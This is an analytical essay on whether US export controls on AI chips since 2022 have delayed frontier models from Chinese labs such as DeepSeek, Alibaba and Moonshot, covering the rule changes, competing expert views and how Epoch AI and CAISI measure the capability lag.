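# Have US chip export controls delayed frontier AI models from Chinese labs? The evidence and how to measure it

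## The chip controls and the labs they affect

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence, which it often refuses, before they sell advanced AI chips to China. AI chips are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI systems, and the American company Nvidia makes the best-known ones. The controls also cover the machines and software used to make such chips. Slowing China's development of advanced AI is one of several reasons US officials have given for the policy. Judging whether the controls have had that effect requires finding out whether Chinese labs have released their frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time) later, or trained them at smaller scale, than they would have without the controls.

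Nobody can observe the models that Chinese labs would have released without the controls. Economists call this missing outcome the counterfactual, and the effect of the controls is the difference between it and what happened. For chipmaking, there is at least a specific order to reason from. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a guest commentary, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits, in 2019 if the Dutch government had not stopped the sale under US pressure. There is no comparable record for a model. A lab that releases a model four months late may have lacked chips, money, good data or a working training recipe, and the delay looks much the same from outside.

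### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, developers have it predict the next token (a fragment of text), measure the error, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips have circuits dedicated to those multiplications and fast memory to supply the numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses these features, among others, to define an AI chip.

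Researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. "Compute" means how much of this a lab has available or uses. As a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six FLOP per parameter per training token, counting only the parameters the model activates for each token. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. The run would take about 17 days on 10,000 of these chips and about ten weeks on 2,500. The lab with fewer chips can wait longer, or train a smaller model on less text to finish on time. It also needs chips for the experiments before the final run, which often use more compute than the run itself.

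The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them (interconnect bandwidth) matters as well as the speed of each chip. Interconnect bandwidth was central to Nvidia's first response to the controls.

Running a finished model for users, called inference or serving, strains the hardware differently than training does. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token of an answer, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. The computation needed grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it restricted access to its paid service, and AI Frontiers presumes that it had too few chips to meet demand. Training and serving mostly compete for the same chips, so a lab with a shortage can ration service and still release models on schedule.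 A study of release dates alone would miss that shortage.

The case for chip controls is based on the observation that more compute has generally produced better models. Researchers found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way, described by "scaling laws", as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues describe this growth as a major driver of better capabilities. According to AI Frontiers, US officials were following this trend, which is why their policy shifted in 2022 from holding back China's technology in general to constraining its AI industry. But better algorithms and data also improve models, so a lab with a quarter of the chips will not necessarily build noticeably worse models.

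There is also reason to expect any effect to build up slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, if the speed limit on exports stays fixed, after three years the best systems elsewhere would use chips about four times as fast as when the limit began. A limit that slowed Chinese labs only a little in 2023 could slow them much more by 2026 without any change in the rules.

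### The rules, by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. In August 2022, the government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's two strongest chips, the A100 and the H100, to China, according to Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026. Neither chip was therefore freely on sale to China when the first major public rules appeared that October.

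- October 2022: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials announced licence requirements for advanced AI chips, for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers and for equipment to make advanced chips. Nvidia could still sell the A800 and H800, which it had adapted from the A100 and H100 to comply.
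- October 2023: The Bureau changed its thresholds so that they covered the A800 and H800. It also extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China wherever in the world they take delivery, as it set out in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Nvidia could still sell the H20, a much slower chip that it designed for the Chinese market.
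- December 2024: New rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, along with 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia could still sell the H20.
- April 2025: The government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, which for the moment left it with none of these chips to sell. From August 2025 it granted licences for some H20 sales, and officials said they expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue.
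- January 2026: The Bureau began to consider licences for the H200, a far stronger chip, case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers, though Beijing set limits of its own on purchases.
- November 2026: A rule in force since 19 November requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it still had US approval.

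The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for speed and one for interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia gave the H800 slower links between chips but about the same arithmetic speed as the restricted H100. Chinese buyers could legally import the H800 for roughly a year, and a skilled engineering team could partly work around the slower links. Any estimate that dates the effect of the controls from October 2022 has to allow for this.

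The 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test and kept the speed test. The rules measure speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and it also exceeds a limit on "performance density", which is TPP relative to the chip's area. Officials said that without the density limit, companies could buy more of a smaller chip and combine them into something just as powerful, Export Compliance Daily reported.

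The H20 complied with these limits because it was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory suited it to serving models. In April 2025 the US therefore began requiring a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, regardless of arithmetic speed. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) said the change made a line designed to satisfy the earlier curbs essentially useless. Nvidia eventually took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

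The limits on memory work less directly. They matter most for the AI chips that Chinese companies design themselves, since these need high-bandwidth memory as much as Nvidia's do and most of China's supply comes from abroad. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the memory limits first among eight major actions in the December 2024 package.

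The H200 policy looks like a sharp loosening on paper. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. Applicants must certify, among other things, that total shipments to China will not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on the way, where they incur a 25% tariff. In practice, few chips were sold at first. Nvidia reported in its May 2026 filing that it had earned nothing under the H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Sales came later. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, puts them at $2.4 billion for the quarter reported in November, all from Hopper chips, the product generation that includes the H200. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress,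 told investors that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). The January decision therefore put few chips into Chinese data centres before the middle of 2026, and it has probably not affected many models yet.

### What officials said the controls were for

The US government has put military use first in nearly everything it has published on the controls. In 2022 officials wrote that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The 2023 announcement repeated the point and tied it to AI, and a legal summary on Mondaq describes the new thresholds as an attempt to cover chips useful for training advanced AI with potential military applications. The controls also affect general-purpose models because the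 same chips can train a military model or a chatbot. The Bureau restricts the chips themselves because it has no dependable way to tell from outside which kind of model a Chinese data centre is working on.

The plainest statement that the controls were meant to slow AI itself dates from December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists two primary objectives, to slow China's work on AI systems that could transform warfare and to impair its effort to build its own semiconductor industry. It cites concerns that large models could speed up battlefield decisions, make cyberweapons and biological weapons easier to develop, and aid surveillance of dissidents. Alan Estevez, who then headed the Bureau, said in the same announcement that earlier controls had already hindered China's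 AI capabilities, but he offered no measurement.

A somewhat different aim dates from the start of the controls. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Bureau linked the new rules at a public briefing in October 2022 to a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Because a lead is relative, the policy could succeed on Sullivan's terms even if Chinese models improved very quickly, as long as American models improved as quickly.

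The United States was trying to hold back Chinese chipmaking before it introduced the AI rules. It began pressing the Netherlands over sales of lithography machines to China in 2018, and under the 2022 rules Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips can expect a refusal if they apply for US equipment. Even if these controls worked, they would have had little effect on the models of 2023 or 2024, which Chinese labs could train largely on imported Nvidia chips. They would matter more once those imports had largely stopped.

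The purpose of the controls has become less clear since 2025. Nvidia said in a statement reproduced by TipRanks that the government had told it the H20 requirement addressed the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Less than a year later, the government moved to allow exports of the much better H200. Tang and Tran think the long-term goal of the H200 policy is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but they doubt it will work because Beijing has kept promoting domestic alternatives. They also think Washington has never decided whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow it down or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, does little to resolve this, because the only purpose it gives for the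 rule is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

Release dates are direct evidence about only one of these aims. Even if Chinese labs released every model without delay, the controls might still have kept some chips away from weapons designers or set SMIC back by years.

### The labs

Of the seven Chinese developers that matter most here, three belong to large technology groups that have their own data centres and buy chips in bulk.

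Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and has released many of them as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan family. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the popular chatbot Doubao and keeps most of its strongest models proprietary. It also uses a lot of its computing power to recommend videos, so it is hard to infer how it uses its chips from its public model releases.

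The other four began as start-ups and have far less revenue from other businesses. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund, and its open-weight R1 model made it famous abroad in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Founders have reasons to say such things, but Liang was at least trying to buy chips himself. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names Moonshot and Alibaba as leaders among developers of open-weight models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to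 receive American goods, so it faces restrictions that most of its rivals do not. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes general-purpose language models, video generators and companion chatbots.

Some of these companies may also have used legally purchased chips in ways the rules forbid. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a wire report from April 2025, quotes an outside group that believed Tencent had installed H20s in a data centre where it trained a large model, very probably breaking the limits on supercomputers. The group thought the supercomputer used to train DeepSeek's V3 model probably broke them too. These are inferences, not findings by a court or regulator. If the group is right, the controls restricted these two labs less than the written rules suggest.

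Chinese labs are hard to compare before and after the controls because they had released only a handful of large models by October 2022. Most Chinese companies began to compete seriously in chatbots only after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rules. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023. Zhipu is a partial exception. In August 2022 it and Tsinghua released GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 768 A100 chips over about two months.

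## Three views of what the controls have done

Because there are so few earlier models to compare, people have mostly judged the effects of the controls from how labs behave when chips are short. Nearly all of them accept that Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones, that the controls are part of the reason, and that Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the frontier anyway. But some conclude that the controls have slowed the labs and that early loopholes hid the slowdown, while others think the controls have failed or even helped China. A third group thinks the controls limit how many users Chinese labs can serve, and will limit their next models, more than they have delayed any release so far.

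Most of these writers were also arguing for a policy. Several pieces were written in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, when people were calling for an end to the controls, and others respond to the decision to sell H200s to China.

### A slowdown that loopholes hid

Chris McGuire made this case most fully in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, just after the Trump administration announced that it would approve H200 sales. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, and *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, made it more briefly after the release of R1.

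They start from the view that compute decides who leads. McGuire thinks China matches or beats the United States in data, researchers, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the only American advantage. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that compute was "likely" to be the decisive factor. If they are right, a compute shortage gets worse quickly. At the 4.2-fold yearly growth that McGuire estimates for frontier training runs, a lab that had just enough compute for one and then added no chips would have less than a quarter of what it needed a year later, and about 6% after two years.

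For the controls to work, China must also be unable to fill the gap with its own chips. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. The best American chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and under those plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He expected Huawei to produce only a few per cent of the compute that Nvidia does. He counts Huawei's weakness as a success for the controls because US and allied limits on chipmaking tools keep SMIC on an older manufacturing process.

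McGuire also estimated how much computing power the controls keep out of China. If Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, he calculated, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He calls this a boost of at least two to three years. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) calculated that 890,000 H200s, the most the export cap would allow, would add over 250% to the total processing power it projected for China in 2026. Both estimates are for chips, and McGuire does not convert his two to three years into a delay for any model.

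All of this has to be consistent with the strong models that Chinese labs kept releasing after October 2022. Lin and Heim attribute DeepSeek's models to the chips it had. DeepSeek bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and reported training its V3 model on H800s, which they regard as equal in performance to the banned H100. They say the Commerce Department saw the problem a month after the first rules but took most of another year to fix it. If it had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which are 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than the H100.

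The Foundation for American Innovation adds that the controls had not yet had a chance to "fully bite" because of chip product cycles. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users, and in January 2025 Nvidia had only just begun filling orders for Blackwell, the successor to the H100's generation. The best chips in wide use in America were therefore still close to the ones Chinese companies had stockpiled. Older chips use more electricity and exchange data more slowly, but a company can pay the extra cost for a while. The Foundation expected the American lead to become clear as those stockpiles aged and American labs moved to newer chips.

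But a hidden effect looks the same as no effect, and proponents of this view have always had another gap in the controls to cite. They first cited the H800, then the H20. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, was still listing gaps, including Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services and lawful purchases of large numbers of advanced chips. As long as some gap is open, no Chinese model, however good, can count as evidence against this view.

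The best reply is that proponents of this view identified the gaps in the controls before the government closed them. In January 2025 the Foundation asked the government to restrict the H20 and to control remote access to chips abroad, and it later did both. The Foundation also gave a rough date of two to three years after the October 2023 thresholds, which is between late 2025 and late 2026. On this view, Chinese labs should fall further behind during 2027, because the rental route is now restricted and Nvidia no longer ships the H200. If they do not, supporters will have to attribute the result to smuggling or give up the claim.

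### Failure or backfire

Two months before R1, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that the controls do not work. The three researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied Tencent and argue that Chinese companies still get controlled chips and that better software lets them train good models on weaker ones.

They say Chinese companies get access to chips by stockpiling before each new rule, buying through illegal markets or subsidiaries, and renting from cloud companies. Their own evidence comes from Tencent's publications. The code for an image generator that Tencent released in May 2024 mentions experiments on A100s, and a paper on generating video-game footage, apparently by a Tencent team, reports using eight H100s. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Tencent could have bought A100s legally until August 2022, and eight H100s fit in a single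 server.

Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024 and whose documentation says it was trained on H20s. They checked this against the training code by elimination. The code uses a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a form of direct memory sharing that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. That leaves a handful of candidates, including both the H20 and the H100, so the claim depends on Tencent's word. The code also shows how engineers get more out of limited hardware. Hunyuan-Large activates only some of its parameters for each token, does much of its arithmetic in lower precision, and spreads its training data structures across many chips. The H20's larger memory also helps, at 96 gigabytes compared with 80 for the usual H100.

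How impressive it was to train Hunyuan-Large on H20s depends on how slow the H20 is. Gupta and colleagues say it offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, while RAND says it is 6.7 times slower. RAND's figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' TPP, the measure in the US rules, and is the better guide to training, which is mostly arithmetic. That makes Hunyuan-Large a greater feat of engineering than Gupta and colleagues claim, but it also means that Tencent needed many more chips to train it. Gupta and colleagues call the model state of the art compared with other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but they did not show that H20s could produce a model to match the best American ones.

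*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London institute Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. Demand for AI makes smuggling lucrative, and developers can improve models through better algorithms and design as well as more computation. How quickly AI spreads through an economy also matters, and small models can spread well. The comment concedes that the controls seem to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. It concludes that hardware controls need to be combined with others, such as checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud.

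Other writers go further and argue that the controls have hurt the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) made this case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, shortly after Washington briefly applied export controls to an American AI model as well as to chips. They argue that Chinese models drew closer to American ones during three years of tightening, and that the tightening may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient set of technologies and then give it away. They cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises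 Congress on economic and security relations with China, this openness also helps Chinese labs keep innovating close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute, because outsiders adopt the models and build on them, which speeds up the next round of improvement.

Paul Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* questions whether controls meant for a narrow set of military-relevant technologies have spread far beyond them. In Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, an author from a think tank with corporate supporters judges the policy by whether it has preserved the American lead, which is close to the standard Jake Sullivan set in 2022.

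Nvidia's leaders have also taken this side, in which they have an obvious commercial interest. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until he resigned on 12 November 2026, was one of the most prominent critics of tough limits, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). An essay from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis summarises the usual case for selling in order to rebut it. The case is that the permitted chips are already a generation old, and that Chinese developers who use them stay tied to Nvidia's software instead of moving to Huawei's.

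Beijing's behaviour is some of the best evidence for the backfire argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that after Washington approved the H200, the Chinese government discouraged labs from buying it to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers, even though it was better than any chip made in China. McGuire had read Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining tactic to win approval for better chips. If that was the only reason, Beijing should have welcomed the H200 once it was approved. Nvidia sold some H200s before it stopped shipping them, so Beijing's position was not absolute, but the episode fits Graylin and Rosenwasser's reading better than McGuire's.

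The claim that the controls backfired, by forcing Chinese labs to become efficient, implies that they worked at least in the sense of keeping chips out. This conflicts with the claim that they failed because labs could get all the chips they wanted through smuggling and rental. Both claims can be partly true, for instance if a large company can find chips where a start-up can't, but few of these writers say how much of each they believe.

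RAND objects most strongly to the idea that scarcity is useful. If having less compute made labs more inventive, it argues, start-ups with the fewest chips would lead the field. Labs with plenty of chips also work on efficiency, and they can apply a rival's trick to a much larger run. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that necessity made DeepSeek's engineers look for such tricks, but it compares efficient training to a more fuel-efficient car engine, which makes a large oil reserve worth more. By this argument, a published Chinese technique helps American labs at least as much as Chinese ones. The USCC unintentionally supports this argument when it writes that Chinese advances in model design have become industry standards.

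The reply is that the controls can fail even if scarcity is not an advantage, because a Chinese lab only has to stay close enough to the leaders with the compute it has. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that efficiency is much more central to research in Chinese labs than in American ones, largely out of necessity, and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. I find this a persuasive account of how the labs kept up, but it does not show whether they would have done better with more chips, so RAND's objection stands on that point.

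### A limit on users and on the next models

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, asked in a July 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers whether hardware limits had held back Chinese models, and answered "not really". Chinese and American models were fairly evenly matched on the benchmarks of the time. He thought the controls might instead be making it harder for Chinese firms to run their models for large numbers of people.

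The Asia Society essay, from spring 2026, uses this difference between building a model and serving it to argue for tighter rules. Its example is Zhipu, which released GLM-4.7 in December 2025 and then had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level because demand had overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service also degraded regularly. Miller quotes Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, who suggested that a shortage of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by limiting supply or raising costs. None of these cases involves a delayed model.

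Heavy use can also leave less compute for research. In remarks covered by eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much compute and put much of it into research for their next generation of models, while daily demand takes up most of what Chinese labs have. According to Lin and Heim, developers also use the answers of deployed models to train better ones, so a lab that can serve less has less data to learn from. On this account, the damage would appear late, when a lab is missing models that it lacked the spare chips to develop.

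Chan combines this view with parts of the other two. He told the committee that the controls had helped slow Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get. He also said that the labs had still stayed close behind the American leaders, probably through a mix of efficiency, smuggling, overseas computing and distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). In the longer run, he thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking and are unlikely to halt progress in AI.

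Chan attributes the shortage of compute to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire sees the same difference in spending but argues that Chinese companies spend less because they cannot buy the chips to fill a large data centre. Liang Wenfeng's remark that money was never DeepSeek's problem supports McGuire's view, but DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and most start-ups do not. If capital is a large part of the problem, Chinese labs without the controls would have bought far fewer chips than McGuire's figure of three million H200s a year, and the controls explain less of the gap.

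China seems to have chips to spare, which is an objection to the claim about serving. Miller himself cites media reports that up to 80% of the country's AI chips may be unused. The rules also left serving chips on sale for a long time. In 2025, when the H20 was still legal, ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* complained that US rules concentrated on training hardware and did little to restrict chips for running models, which Chinese labs already did efficiently.

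Miller answers that the idle chips are in the wrong places. Many belong to medium-sized data centres that lack the stability to serve models at scale, and state-owned companies have often run them badly. Zhipu could not have met its demand from a half-empty facility unfit for the work. This is plausible, but it makes poor management part of the cause, and that part cannot be attributed to the controls. Miller raises the possibility that the controls encouraged state-owned firms to buy chips they did not need, but says the evidence for this is weak.

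Because Qwen and GLM have open weights, users abroad can run them on unrestricted Nvidia chips, so a Chinese lab can reach those users without running the models for them. A lab that is short of chips then loses revenue and user feedback, but its models continue to spread. This would explain how the Asia Society essay can report overloaded servers for the same months in which Graylin and Rosenwasser find that Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

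### What each view leads one to expect

All three camps expect Chinese labs to use smuggled and rented chips, because each accepts that legal supply falls short, so evidence of that use does little to show which view is right. Chan's estimate of a capability lag of several months is also compatible with all three. Whether the lag grows or shrinks after 2025 is more informative, and so is what happens to labs when a source of chips closes.

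The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is the best opportunity so far to watch that happen. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed chip curbs for delays to Chinese models, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent had said that month that its next model would be late, and Alibaba that its cloud growth would slow before returning to its earlier pace in 2028. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expected the tighter rules to restrict chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop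 its own, roughly as Chan had told Congress.

These reports are not yet enough to settle the matter. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* recounts that American AI companies were blocking distillation at the same time, so the rule, the blocking, or both could have delayed a model that winter. The rule was also only days old, so a lab whose release was delayed in November 2026 had probably been in difficulty before it took effect.

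Few of the writers made a prediction about all five of the observations below. Where they did not, the entry follows from their premises.

| Observation | The controls slowed the labs, and loopholes hid it | The controls failed or backfired | The controls limit users and the next models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | Short while stockpiles and loopholes lasted, then growing from about 2026 | Stable or shrinking, whatever the rules | Stable at several months for current models, possibly growing for models that need the largest clusters |
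| Release intervals | Longer than they would have been, and lengthening as old chips age | No lasting change after new rules | Little change so far, with rationed or unreliable service instead; longer for the next generation |
| Size of training runs | Smaller than American runs, with a widening gap and weaker models as a result | Smaller, with little loss of quality because labs need less compute | Large enough for competitive models now, but falling behind as serving takes up chips |
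| Use of smuggled or rented chips | Heavy while gaps stay open; progress slows when enforcement closes them | Heavy and persistent, with new routes replacing closed ones | Enough to keep training going, too little to serve users at scale |
| When the rules tighten | Late or smaller models once existing chips no longer suffice | A brief disruption, then workarounds and faster growth in Chinese chipmaking | Caps on users and slower cloud growth first, late models afterwards |

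## How far behind Chinese models are, and how that is measured

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 range from a few weeks to a year. Much of the spread arises because analysts use different tests, define catching up differently, and sometimes compare gaps in points directly with gaps in months.

### Release interval, slip and capability lag

The release interval is the time between one major model from a lab and its next, and outsiders can calculate it from public release dates. Slip is the time between a model's planned release date and its actual one, but outsiders often know the planned date only from leaks. Capability lag is how many months after a US model's release a Chinese model matches it on a given measure, and calculating it requires results for both models on the same test.

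A chip shortage can have different effects on a lab's lag behind American models, the interval between its releases, and its slip past a planned release date. Suppose a Chinese lab releases a model in September 2024 that matches an American one from March 2024, a lag of six months. It plans its next model for March 2025 and expects it to match an American model from September 2024, but then finds that it has too few chips. If it shrinks the training run and keeps the date, the release interval is six months and the slip is zero, but the weaker model matches only an American model from May 2024, so the lag grows to ten months. If it instead finishes the full run slowly and releases in June 2025, the interval is nine months, the slip is three and the lag is nine. Release dates alone would show no effect in the first case.

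Capability lag is the most useful of the three measures because it reflects both responses. It also reflects many things unrelated to the Chinese lab. If an American company releases a model a month early, every Chinese lab's lag behind that model grows by a month.

### How Epoch AI computes the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has calculated the lag day by day from 2023 to December 2025. It starts from its Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The technique, item response theory, comes from exam design. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index assigns each benchmark a difficulty *d*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which captures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *c*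 should then score about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*c* − *d*))).

Epoch chooses the values of *a*, *c* and *d* that best reproduce all the known scores together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The lag calculation has four steps:

1. For each country, Epoch keeps only the models that had the highest index score of any from that country when they came out. It drops the first one on each side, because its data start in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier.
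2. For a given day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model available.
3. It finds the last day on which the best American model was no better than that, treating scores within one point as equal.
4. The time between those two days is the lag. Epoch repeats this for every day and takes the average.

GPT-4 is the clearest example of the lag. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched its score for more than a year. The lag is counted from the last day on which American models were no better than Chinese ones, so it grew by a day every day during that period. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, after a lag of 14 months, the longest in the series. The shortest is four months and the mean is seven.

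The measured lag depends heavily on the day it is taken, because it grows until a better Chinese model arrives and then drops suddenly. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in late January, scored 148. The first clearly better American model was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag was a little under six months. By the end of March, with no stronger Chinese model yet, it was nearly eight months. In early April Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored about as high as GPT-5, and the lag fell below five months. These swings could have happened without any change in either country's pace of progress during those ten weeks.

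The measured lag can also change when Epoch revises its scores. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the lag by Epoch's rule was eight months. After getting more test results, Epoch raised its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 144.6 to 146.5, within a point of o3. The American model that DeepSeek trailed was now GPT-5, released in August, which cut the lag for the same date to about four months. Epoch's uncertainty range for DeepSeek-V3.2 was six points wide, so a two-point revision is not surprising, and a difference of two or three months between single dates is weak evidence of a real change.

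### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The four-month figure uses a generous rule. Epoch resampled its test results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model won in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

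The same institute had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, well under the seven-month lag it found for Chinese models over nearly the same period. Meta's Llama models probably account for part of the difference, because they are American and were among the strongest open-weight models in the early years.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months. According to CAISI, the results DeepSeek published put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

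CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form in which a model's chance of solving a question depends only on the difference between the model's capability and the question's difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times better.

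That gap is very small on some individual tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three high-school mathematics contests, beating Opus 4.6 on each. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

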